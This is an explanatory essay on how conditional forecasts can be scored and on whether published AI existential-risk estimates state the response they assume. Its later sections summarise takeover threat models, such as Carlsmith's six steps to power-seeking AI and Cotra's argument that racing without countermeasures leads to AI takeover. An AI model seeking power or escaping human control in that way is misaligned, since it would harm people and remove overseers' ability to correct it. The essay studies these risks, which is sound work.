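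An unlikely condition doesn't by itself give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a proper score stays proper when there is only a fixed chance that anyone will apply it. But forecasters can have a reason to misreport when the forecast itself affects whether the condition is met.

If a response to the virus is 70% likely whatever the forecaster publishes, exaggerating the 60% to 95% lowers the expected score by 0.3 × 0.35², or about 0.04 points. If instead a figure of 95% would frighten every government into responding, the 95% is never scored, and exaggerating raises the expected score. An honest forecaster expects 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.24) = −0.135, while the exaggerator expects −0.09, because what happens after a response is easier to predict. People may be glad of the exaggeration in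 this case, but they can't tell from the score that the forecaster exaggerated.

### The option nobody tries

Misreporting can also lead to a worse decision. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), who studied how to pay an expert whose forecasts guide a choice. A decision-maker will take whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The expert knows that the true chances are 50% and 25%.

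| | Forecast for the 50% option | Forecast for the 25% option | Option taken | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | 50% | 25% | The 50% option | −0.25 |
| Dishonest expert | 20% | 25% | The 25% option | −0.19 |

The −0.19 comes from −(0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²). By understating the better option, the expert steers the decision-maker to the worse one, which is easier to predict. An auditor checking this expert's record would find nothing wrong, because the forecast for the option taken was exactly right and nobody tried the other one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the original version of the example, which uses the logarithm of the probability as the score. The dishonest expert does better there too, scoring about −0.56 to the honest expert's −0.69.

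Othman and Sandholm proved that when a single expert advises a decision-maker who always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both that the decision-maker takes the best option and that the expert is honest about it. A rule is symmetric if the expert's score doesn't depend on which outcomes people would prefer.

Boeken and colleagues generalise part of this. When the forecasts fully determine the choice, the figures for the rejected options can affect a proper score only by changing which option is chosen. So if forecasts of 60% and 95% would both make governments respond, they must receive the same score, and no scoring rule can give the forecaster a reason to prefer the true one.

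Their Theorem 2 gives an even more pessimistic result. It assumes that forecasts affect the outcome only through the response, the condition that makes correct conditional forecasts possible. It also assumes either that people always choose a definite response to a given forecast or that every response always has some chance of being chosen. The theorem covers any score that sometimes rewards a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event more than a perfect forecast of a hard one. The Brier score does this, since a forecast of 15% for a 10% risk loses about 0.09 points on average and a perfect forecast of a coin toss loses 0.25. For every such score, people could react to forecasts in a way that lets a forecaster score better by misstating even the forecast for the response they then choose. The proof relies on people picking the hard-to-predict option whenever the forecast is close to correct.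 Few governments behave like that, so although the theorem rules out a general guarantee of honesty, it doesn't show that forecasters will usually lie.

Each assumption in the older result suggests a way to avoid that result. A decision-maker can drop the symmetry assumption and pay the expert a share of the decision's benefits, so that the expert also wants the best option. But somebody has to put a number on how good each outcome is, which Hudson considers very hard in general, and the decision-maker still pays the same for the 60% forecast as for the 95% one.

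Hudson replaces the single expert with two or more who compete, and scores each only on how far they beat the average of the others. An expert gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards an option that is easy to forecast, because the others can forecast it just as easily. Hudson proves that if all the experts know the true probabilities and the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option, the decision-maker will take the best option and get an accurate forecast for it. The experts still have little incentive to be honest about the rejected options. A stricter version rewards that honesty too, by having the decision-maker take an option on which the experts disagree whenever there is one. In the virus example, a government could then have to ignore an epidemic because its advisers disagree about what would happen if it did.

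### Choosing at random

The remaining assumption is that the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the decision-maker should instead give every option some probability, draw one at random, and divide the forecaster's score by the chosen option's probability. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) explain why this works in *Securities Based Decision Markets*. An option with probability φ and score s contributes φ × s/φ = s to the expected total, so the forecaster does best to treat every option as if it were certain to be scored.

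In the two-option example, the honest expert's expected score is now −0.25 − 0.19 = −0.44, while the expert who reports 20% for the better option expects a score of −0.53. Lying no longer improves the expected score, however small the chance that the decision-maker takes the worse option.

The method is mathematically sound, but it requires a government to be willing to let a catastrophe happen. Suppose the government draws lots and ignores the virus one time in a hundred. Ignoring the virus raises the risk of catastrophe by 50 percentage points, so the lottery raises it by half a point. If the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, using the lottery to get honest forecasts would cause 500 deaths on average. No minister could defend that, and forecasters would rightly doubt that the government would go through with it.

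Reducing the chance that the government ignores the virus doesn't help much. If that chance is one in a million, the organiser has to multiply the score for that branch by a million. At one euro a point, a forecaster who put the chance of harm at 95% would owe about €900,000 if the virus then did none. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) lists such erratic rewards and large possible losses among the method's drawbacks.

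Even an acceptable lottery would only give forecasters a reason to be honest, and honest forecasters can be mistaken. In 99 cases out of 100, nobody would learn whether the 60% was right. Lotteries are much more useful for small decisions that officials make many times, such as which towns get a scarce test first. Boeken and colleagues have another method for repeated cases, which subtracts an estimate of how hard the event was to predict, so that forecasters no longer score better on easy questions. It needs at least two cases of each response, so using it for deadly pandemics would require the world to ignore two of them.

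### Places that responded differently

Nobody needs to draw lots if enough places choose differently by themselves. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, work out what researchers can learn from such differences. They begin by splitting the gap between a projection and the outcome into two parts:

observed gap = model error + scenario error

Model error is the difference between what the model projected and what would have happened under its assumptions. Scenario error is the difference between what would have happened under those assumptions and what did happen. The two can cancel out, so a bad model can look accurate. The CDC's Ebola projection for Sierra Leone may be an example, because it came fairly close to the reported cases even though it assumed no additional measures would be taken and governments did take some.

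Researchers can isolate the model error by using data from many places to estimate what would have happened under the assumed conditions. For example, if the projections assumed that 50% of people would get vaccinated, researchers can measure how hospital admissions varied with vaccination across American states and use that to estimate each state's admissions at 50%. Alternatively, they can rerun each model with each state's actual vaccination rate, see how the errors vary with that rate, and use that pattern to estimate the error at 50%.

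Howerton and Lessler tried both methods on simulated epidemics in 50 places, so they knew the true spread of model errors. Estimating the missing outcomes recovered that spread in 10 of 20 tests, and extending the errors did so in 14. Both methods were more accurate than comparing each outcome with the nearest scenario, which was systematically biased.

The simulation's conditions were favourable because it drew each place's vaccination rate at random, regardless of how fast the disease spread there, and because the better-performing versions could use the true speed of spread as an input. Real places respond more when they are in more danger, so a response that works can appear to do harm unless researchers have also measured the danger.

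The comparison also needs places that did roughly what the warning assumed. If every country responded somewhat, a statistician has to extrapolate to what would have happened with no response. No such comparison is possible when a danger threatens the whole world at once.

### Putting the real conditions into the old model

If people did something other than what a projection assumed, researchers can replace the assumed behavior with what happened and test the model alone. This approach suits climate science because a given amount of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether a law, a recession or cheap solar panels determined how much people emitted. RealClimate (2019) points out that a model with perfect physics would still have projected the wrong warming if its makers had assumed that carbon dioxide would reach 450 parts per million by 2020, as some did.

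Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections from between 1970 and 2001 against temperatures up to 2017. They didn't actually rerun the old models. They compared how much warming each model produced per unit of forcing, which is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other influences, with the same ratio in the real world. To express the result in degrees, they multiplied it by the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre:

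implied warming at doubling = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% range for the difference between the two included zero.

| | Consistent | Too much warming | Too little warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature alone | 10 of 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 14 of 17 | 2 | 1 |

This is good evidence that the models had the physics about right, though the improvement from 10 to 14 may slightly overstate how much the correction helped. Each projection also received a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no change. Some projections improved a lot after the correction and others got worse, and the average was 0.69 both before and after. Several models from the 1970s had matched the temperature record partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. They warmed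 too readily because they left out the time that oceans take to absorb heat, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

The best-known case is the set of projections that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, and that Hansen presented to the US Congress. Scenario A had fast growth in emissions, Scenario C had drastic cuts, and Scenario B was in between and, the paper suggested, "perhaps the most plausible". Scenario B overestimated later warming by about 54%, and critics have often cited it as a failure. But its forcing grew 27% faster than the real one, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. In Scenario A the forcing grew 97% too fast. Per unit of forcing, both are consistent with observations. (Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 still leaves Scenario B about a fifth too warm, which is within the uncertainty.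 Part of that excess arises because the model's figures are for air temperature everywhere, and the observations use water temperature at sea.)

Scenario C came from the same model but failed the corrected test. Its forcing hardly changed after 2000, and the ratio of warming to forcing becomes unreliable when forcing stops growing while the planet is still warming in response to earlier increases. Scenario C failed because its conditions were too far from what happened for the correction to work, not because the model had become worse. Anyone checking a no-action forecast after a strong response should expect the same difficulty.

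To test the epidemic model behind Imperial College's Report 9 in this way, researchers would have to enter the dates of every lockdown and a measure of how careful people were, rather than just gas concentrations. The measure of carefulness is much harder to get than the dates. Howerton and Lessler add that the people who rerun a model must be honest, because by then they know the outcome and can adjust the settings to fit it. Howerton and Lessler suggest preparing a simplified version beforehand that gives the full model's projection for any conditions.

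### When reality happened to match

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022, each combining the work of four to nine teams. Most rounds had four scenarios, for example pairing high or low vaccination with a more or less infectious variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) scored the projections only for periods when reality had stayed close to a scenario's assumptions.

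They first discarded every week after a variant that the scenarios hadn't anticipated became dominant nationally. This happened in 7 of the 14 rounds, and the scenarios lasted an average of 22 weeks (median 16). For each remaining week, they kept the one or two scenarios closest to what happened. That left 292 combinations of a scenario and a week, 31% of the total.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
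|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes within the Hub's 95% ranges | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes within a typical single team's 95% ranges | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Hub's error against assuming no change | 46% lower | 39% lower | 58% lower |
| Hub's error against forecasts made four weeks ahead | 48% higher | 41% higher | 104% higher |

The combined projections were overconfident, but much less so than the individual teams' projections. They performed worse than the four-week forecasts, which had the advantage of more recent data. The middle projection correctly predicted only 24% of the increases.

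If the models were sound and the team had picked the right scenarios, those scenarios should have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues think that in the other 18, the projections may sometimes have been right for the wrong reasons, because errors in the model cancelled errors in the assumptions. Howerton and Lessler now recommend this kind of evaluation only when nothing better is possible.

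The team could compare assumed vaccination with official counts, but three rounds also included assumptions about distancing and similar measures, and the team lacked the data to check whether those had held. This gap is in the part of the evaluation that matters most for warnings. Unless someone measures distancing, a forecast conditional on "moderate distancing" can't be tested, even if distancing was in fact moderate.

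### Paying people to agree

An organiser could also ask a panel of experts to decide afterwards what would have happened without a response, and score the forecasters against its verdict. Every question can then be scored, including those whose condition was never met. But forecasters then try to predict the panel's verdict, and if the panel shares their mistakes, those mistakes will raise their scores.

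Reciprocal scoring does not need the panel. In the version that Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), forecasters work in separate groups, and each group earns more the closer its median is to another group's. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each group expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on.

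In one trial, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts on ten tasks. Those scored reciprocally did as well as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. Lehmann points out, however, that participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, rather than those of their equals as in the proposal. They may have assumed that this team would be close to the truth, which makes the result less informative about groups of experts who have only each other to go by. A second study used the method to estimate how much various policies would reduce COVID-19 deaths, but no one could check those estimates.

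*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes the method for forecasting catastrophes. One clear advantage is that forecasters can be paid immediately, whereas a promise of payment after a global catastrophe, as Lehmann notes, motivates nobody.

Reciprocal scoring is weak because it rewards agreement, which is only sometimes a sign of truth. Lehmann's example of the simplest such scheme is a game in which two players label the same picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Using group medians, as reciprocal scoring does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose an epidemiologist has unpublished data showing that the virus carries a 60% risk, while everyone else thinks the risk is 20%. If the other group hasn't seen the data,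 an answer of 60% will score badly, so the scheme discourages the epidemiologist from giving the warning people most need to hear.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to solve this by letting forecasters see each other's forecasts. People report one after another, and after each report the market closes with a fixed probability. When it closes, the organiser pays most participants according to how much each of them moved the forecast towards the last one, and pays the final few a flat fee. The last forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the person making it has seen all the earlier reports and so knows more than anyone before. The epidemiologist can now report 60% and profit if later forecasters are persuaded.

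They will be persuaded if the assumptions hold. Participants must be rational and know that the others are too, their pieces of information must be independent of one another given the truth, and they must all have started from the same probabilities before learning anything. Under these conditions honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. Brown and McCormick (2026) conclude in *Carroll Mechanisms* that the scheme can't ensure honesty without shared starting probabilities. People who disagree about an unprecedented danger usually don't have them.

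Wang and Pfeiffer's paper on proxies makes a more modest proposal. A decision-maker with private evidence, such as an unpublished laboratory result on how fast the virus spreads, can ask the forecasters to predict that evidence and score them on it. The choice of response then no longer affects anybody's score, so the decision-maker is free to take the best option. The evidence has to be related to the danger and independent of what the forecasters know, and the forecasters have to trust the decision-maker not to change it.

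Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding forecasts that nobody can verify, and found the evidence for them too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. Many are so complicated that participants can't see why they should be honest. The schemes' results can still be a useful record of informed opinion, but strong agreement among participants shouldn't count as a successful test of the forecast.

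### Registering a warning

None of these methods can score the 60% directly once governments respond. A warner can still arrange matters so that people can check something related to it, by depositing a few things with a third party before anyone knows how governments will react:

1. Precise definitions of the response and the catastrophe. For the response, Howerton and Lessler advise using a quantity that people can measure, preferably on a continuous scale, such as the share of people vaccinated by a given date.
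2. A probability for the response, and a probability of catastrophe with and without it. The warner should say whether these last two describe what a response would cause or only what tends to accompany it.
3. Forecasts of things that people can observe before a response could affect them. For the virus, these might include how fast cases double in the first weeks and what share of the earliest patients die.
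4. The model or reasoning that leads from those early facts to the 60%, in a form that a stranger can rerun with the measures that governments actually take. A page of arithmetic is better than nothing.
5. Forecasts for particular places that are likely to respond late or weakly, with a list of the other ways in which those places differ.
6. A plan for the evaluation, which names the evaluator, the date, and the results that would make the warner lower the 60%. Howerton and Lessler recommend fixing the plan at the start, so that nobody can choose a flattering method later.

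It also helps if a sceptic registers numerical forecasts for the same questions. Evaluators can then compare the two sets, and neither forecaster gains an advantage merely because events took the more predictable course.

| What the warner registered | If governments respond | If they do not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of a response | Scored | Scored |
| 10% risk with a response | Scored | Annulled |
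| 60% risk without a response | Annulled, but open to indirect checks | Scored |
| Early spread and death rate | Scored | Scored |
| Model rerun with actual measures | Checked | Checked |

Suppose the warner gave an 80% chance that, before any measures, cases would double in less than a week. A sceptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% gave this a 20% chance. Cases double in five days, governments respond, and no catastrophe follows. The quiet outcome still favours the sceptic by 1.1 to 1, but the doubling time favours the warner by 4 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they favour the warner by about 3.6 to 1, even though the 60% forecast was never tested.

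They support the 60% only to the extent that a fast-spreading virus is also catastrophic. A forecaster can be right about the doubling time but wrong about how many patients would die once the hospitals were full. A successful response keeps the hospitals from filling, so the second estimate is never tested.

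## Whether AI risk estimates say what response they assume

Few published estimates of AI risk come with the definitions and conditions that a registered warning would have. Many consist of a single number, which people in the field call p(doom), short for "probability of doom". People also define doom differently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes Wikipedia's list of these numbers as estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, but a footnote quotes Wikipedia's own definition, which covers all "existentially catastrophic outcomes" of AI. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's potential. Extinction would do that, and so would permanently losing control to machines that left some people alive. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that extinction would follow about a quarter of AI takeovers. Someone who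 agrees, and who puts the risk of a takeover at 40%, can honestly report a p(doom) of 40% if doom means takeover or 10% if it means extinction.

### Building AI and responding to it

People also confuse two conditions that a forecast of AI risk may contain: that somebody builds advanced AI, and that society responds to it in a particular way. For example, "If we build superintelligent AI, there is a 22% chance that it destroys us" states only the first.

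Suppose a forecaster thinks that somebody is 50% likely to build such a system this century, and that governments are 60% likely to impose strict safety rules. If somebody builds it, the risk is 10% with the rules and 40% without them. If nobody does, there is no risk. The forecaster then has four figures to choose from:

| | Whether or not anybody builds it | If somebody builds it |
|---|---|---|
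| Whatever governments do | 11% | 22% |
| If governments impose no rules | 20% | 40% |

The 20% and the 22% are nearly equal, but they are conditional on different things. The 22% is the risk once the machine arrives, which is useful to someone deciding how worried to be at that point. Legislators can use the 20% to see the risk this century if parliament does nothing.

This calculation assumes that the rules don't affect whether anybody builds the system. But some proposed responses, such as an international ban, are meant to stop anybody from building it. The two conditions then overlap, because "if somebody builds it" already implies that the main response has failed.

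### Ord's one in six

The philosopher Toby Ord is one of the few people to explain which response his figures assume. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose aims conflict with ours) at 1 in 10. He wrote that the estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together", and that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

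In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), Ord said he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3 if people carried on mostly ignoring the dangers. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He expects humanity to remove one bullet, which would leave a risk of about 17%. He thinks that with enough effort it could remove more or less both, which would leave a risk not much above zero.

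Koehler asked whether business as usual meant continuing roughly today's efforts rather than making none, and Ord agreed. His 1 in 3 is therefore close to a current-policy baseline, and he gave no figure for a world that makes no effort. He also said that business as usual is hard to define, because present trends could stay at the same level or continue in the same direction. If spending on AI safety were growing by 30% a year, it would be nearly fourteen times as high after ten years on the second reading. Ord made the expected-response figure his main estimate partly because of this ambiguity, and partly because a probability normally means a best guess at what will happen.

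His guess about the response is itself a forecast and could be wrong. He expects people to take the dangers seriously as the technologies mature, because the technologies' power will become impossible to ignore, there will be near misses, and the arguments are good. Someone who expects people to remain complacent could accept everything he says about the dangers and still reject his estimate of 1 in 6.

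Ord gave the higher figure only for all the risks together, so doubling his 10% for AI would be a guess. If the risks are independent, a total of 1 in 6 with AI at 10% leaves about 7% for everything else. Under business as usual, the AI figure would then be about 28% if all the extra risk came from AI, and still 10% if none of it did. Ord named AI and engineered pandemics as the two areas where he expected efforts to make a difference, so his business-as-usual figure for AI would presumably fall between 10% and 28%.

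Ord also split his 10% estimate for AI into two parts: a 50% chance that somebody creates something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The 20% is conditional on building such AI but still includes the response he expects. Quoting it as his estimate of the danger "if we do nothing" confuses the condition that AI is built with the condition that nobody responds.

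Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord repeated the 1 in 10 estimate and said that none of his main figures had changed much. But he thought that the race between large technology companies had made things worse, that governments had begun to take the danger seriously, and that the shift to language models had had mixed effects. An unconditional forecast can stay the same when the danger grows and the response improves, so a reader who sees only the 1 in 10 can't tell whether that happened or nothing changed.

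### What AI Impacts asked

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who have published at the main AI conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with the last set of results still to come when the FAQ appeared. The 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), contained four questions about the worst outcomes:

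| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as extinction, assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |

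High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Only the last question is conditional on somebody building such machines. None of the four mentions laws, safety research or any other response, and only the third has a deadline. The first two questions had the same medians in 2022.

Strictly, a question that mentions no response to AI risk calls for an unconditional forecast, but nobody knows how many respondents gave one. Some may have assumed that the industry would stay on its 2023 path.

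The results suggest that respondents were not very careful about conditions. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the second question should get a lower answer than the first, but its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps the words "inability to control" made people imagine a world in which the response had already failed. Assuming that advanced AI will exist ought to raise the risk if it does anything, and yet the fourth question had the lowest mean. (It also asked people to divide 100% among several outcomes, good and bad, which may have lowered their figures for the worst one.)

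The form of the question may also affect the answers of people who aren't AI researchers. The survey paper cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people saw the odds of some unlikely events first. No plausible difference in the assumed response could change the estimates that much.

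### The tournament and Carlsmith's six steps

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject specialists estimated a long list of risks, argued about them in teams, and revised their figures. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. This question is better than the survey's because it has a date and a precise outcome, but it doesn't specify what response to assume either.

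People often quote only one of the two medians. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, write that forecasters in the tournament estimated a risk of roughly 3%. That was the AI specialists' figure, about eight times the superforecasters'. (Their own study is one of the few that ask about more than one level of mitigation.)

The institute now also runs a panel of experts who answer questions about AI repeatedly over several years. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. Rapid progress includes AI that outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. A reader objected that the summary misreported what the experts had answered. Either way, the experts were forecasting what AI will be able to do. Their forecasts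 bear on the first condition, that somebody builds advanced AI, but do not cover how society responds or whether a catastrophe follows.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a more transparent estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke the danger up to 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
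|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
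| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%. (He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.) The first step is whether advanced AI becomes possible, and treating that as certain raises the total from 5% to 8%. Society's response is included in three of the steps rather than having its own. It is part of the third, since safety research could make the problem easier, and of the fourth and fifth, since people might hold systems back or correct them after a first disaster.

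So Carlsmith's total is an unconditional forecast, and readers who expect a different response can adjust the total. Someone who thinks that governments will ignore every early accident might raise the fifth step from 40% to 80%, which doubles the total to 10%. But the 40% combines how strong the machines will be with how well people will react, so readers who disagree with it may be disagreeing about either.

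### Heads of laboratories and leading researchers

Public figures usually give less detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several of their statements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability "that it turns out catastrophic". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio. As quoted, none of these estimates includes a time frame or an assumed response.

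At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That is the top of his earlier range, but he worded the outcome differently, so it isn't clear that he had become more worried. A large part of the response to AI consists of what companies like Anthropic do, so if his estimate is unconditional, it includes a forecast of his own decisions. An outsider doesn't control those decisions, but Amodei does, so the useful figures for him are the risks under each choice he could make, as they are for the government deciding whether to respond to the virus.

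In February 2026, 59 people who had been invited to a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey about the probability of extinction or "permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and it set a date but didn't specify what response to assume. The respondents' comments were more about what counts as disempowerment than about the response. Some would not count a future in which AI systems ran the world according to human values, and one thought that most people already have little control over their lives.

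### Warnings that name a response

The researcher Ajeya Cotra put the condition in the title of *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She assumed that companies race to train the most powerful systems they can, that the training method of the time (human feedback on many kinds of task) is enough to produce them, and that companies make only a basic effort at safety, which keeps the systems well behaved from day to day but does not prepare for a takeover. The first and third assumptions describe the response, and the second describes how the AI is built. She argued that a takeover was likely under these assumptions, but the title does not indicate how likely they are to hold.

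In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anybody builds superintelligent AI using anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The response they want is for everybody to stop, so "if anyone builds it" means both that the AI is built and that this response has failed. A reader could accept the whole argument and still have a p(doom) of 5%, by being 95% sure that governments will prevent anyone from building it. The title is therefore a conditional forecast, though it is easy to misremember as a forecast that everyone will die.

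Other warnings mention a response, but too vaguely to be of much use. *The Precipice Revisited* quotes The Elders, a group of former world leaders, who said in 2023 that AI progress poses an existential threat "without proper global regulation". Like "without adequate mitigation", that phrase could cover many different responses.

A survey can also tell people what response to assume. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about Soares' book. They took AI Impacts' first question and added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the talk. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

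These figures are at least eight times the 5% that researchers gave without the added instruction, but the comparison doesn't isolate the instruction's effect. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and more than two years had passed since the AI Impacts survey. Kestin and Soares mention both points, and add that the audience picked from ranges of probabilities instead of writing in a number. The instruction rules out only outside interference, so respondents could still assume that companies would voluntarily do a great deal of safety work. The paper's abstract mentions unimpeded development in its first sentence, but then gives the 70% as "the probability of existential risk from advanced AI" without repeating the condition.

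The most explicit attempt to separate the two parts comes from a 2023 online forum discussion. One participant put the risk above 95% if governance is "non-existent or mostly ineffective", but was much less sure how likely society is to react well enough to avoid this. Another put the risk of an AI takeover at 50% with no policy effort to prevent it and at 22% with realistic efforts.

### Numbers and words

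This is how the main claims compare:

| Claim | Figure | Outcome | Period | Does it assume that somebody builds advanced AI? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice*, AI | 10% | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | No (50% likely) | Expected response included |
| *The Precipice*, all risks | 1 in 6 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | No | Expected response included |
| Ord's business as usual, all risks | About 1 in 3 | Existential catastrophe | This century | No | Efforts stay roughly as they are |
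| AI researchers, 2023, general question | 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | No | Not stated |
| AI researchers, 2023, loss of control | 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Unclear | Not stated |
| AI researchers, 2023, 100-year question | 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | No | Not stated |
| AI researchers, 2023, long-run impact | 5% | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | Long run | Yes | Not stated |
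| 2022 tournament, AI specialists | 3% | Extinction | By 2100 | No | Not stated |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.38% | Extinction | By 2100 | No | Not stated |
| Carlsmith | 5%, later over 10% | Existential catastrophe | By 2070 | No (65% possible) | Included in several steps |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophe for civilisation | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Leaders in the field, 2026 | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | By 2100 | No | Not stated |
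| Harvard audience, 2026 | 40–60%, then 60–80% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | No | Companies largely unimpeded |
| First forum participant | Over 95% | Extinction, takeover or disempowerment | None | Unclear | Governance absent or mostly ineffective |
| Second forum participant | 50% | AI takeover | None | No | No policy effort |
| Second forum participant | 22% | AI takeover | None | No | Realistic efforts |
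| Cotra | "Likely" | AI takeover | None | Yes | Companies race and make a basic safety effort |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No number | Everyone dies | None | Yes | Nobody stops it, and methods stay much as they are |

Numerical estimates seem to be usually unconditional on the response, while verbal warnings are usually conditional on it, but no one appears to have counted this systematically across the field. The closest thing to a count is Michael Aird's database of existential risk estimates, which lists unconditional and conditional estimates on separate sheets. The May 2020 edition has nine unconditional estimates for AI and four conditional ones. Three of the four are conditional on something about the AI, such as its arriving at all or improving very suddenly. Only the fourth is conditional on a response. In it, the AI researcher Rohin Shah put the risk at about 10% if people who prioritise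 the long-term future made no additional effort.

The count supports the first half of the claim, but it may miss some conditional estimates because Aird was mainly collecting unconditional ones. The estimates were also difficult to sort. AI Impacts' first survey is in the unconditional sheet, even though its question about long-run impact assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist. A different survey that asked essentially the same thing is in the conditional sheet. In the 2023 version, Aird still warned that it is often hard to be sure which other conditions an estimate assumes.

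Most numerical estimates don't say what response they assume. They are unconditional in form, but only Ord says outright that he allowed for the response, though Carlsmith's steps show that he did too. For the surveys and the public figures, readers have to guess whether a number is an unconditional forecast or rests on an unstated assumption that things go on as they are.

The second half of the claim is weaker. Cotra, The Elders, and Yudkowsky and Soares all state conditions. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk, who called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". Neither quotation states a condition. The best-known warning, a one-sentence statement that hundreds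 of researchers and company heads signed in 2023, says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". This implies that mitigation would help but doesn't specify what would happen without it.

In these cases, numerical estimates usually come without the response they assume, while warnings in words sometimes include it, often vaguely. The cases are prominent ones, not a random sample, and some were chosen because they state a response, so conditional claims look more common here than they are.

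### How much of the disagreement this explains

Unfolding Atlas attributes part of the gap between estimates to unstated assumptions about the response. The virus example showed how people who agree about a danger can still report very different overall risks. Similarly, the first forum participant said that nearly all the changes in their overall estimate came from the politics, because their view of the technical danger hardly moved.

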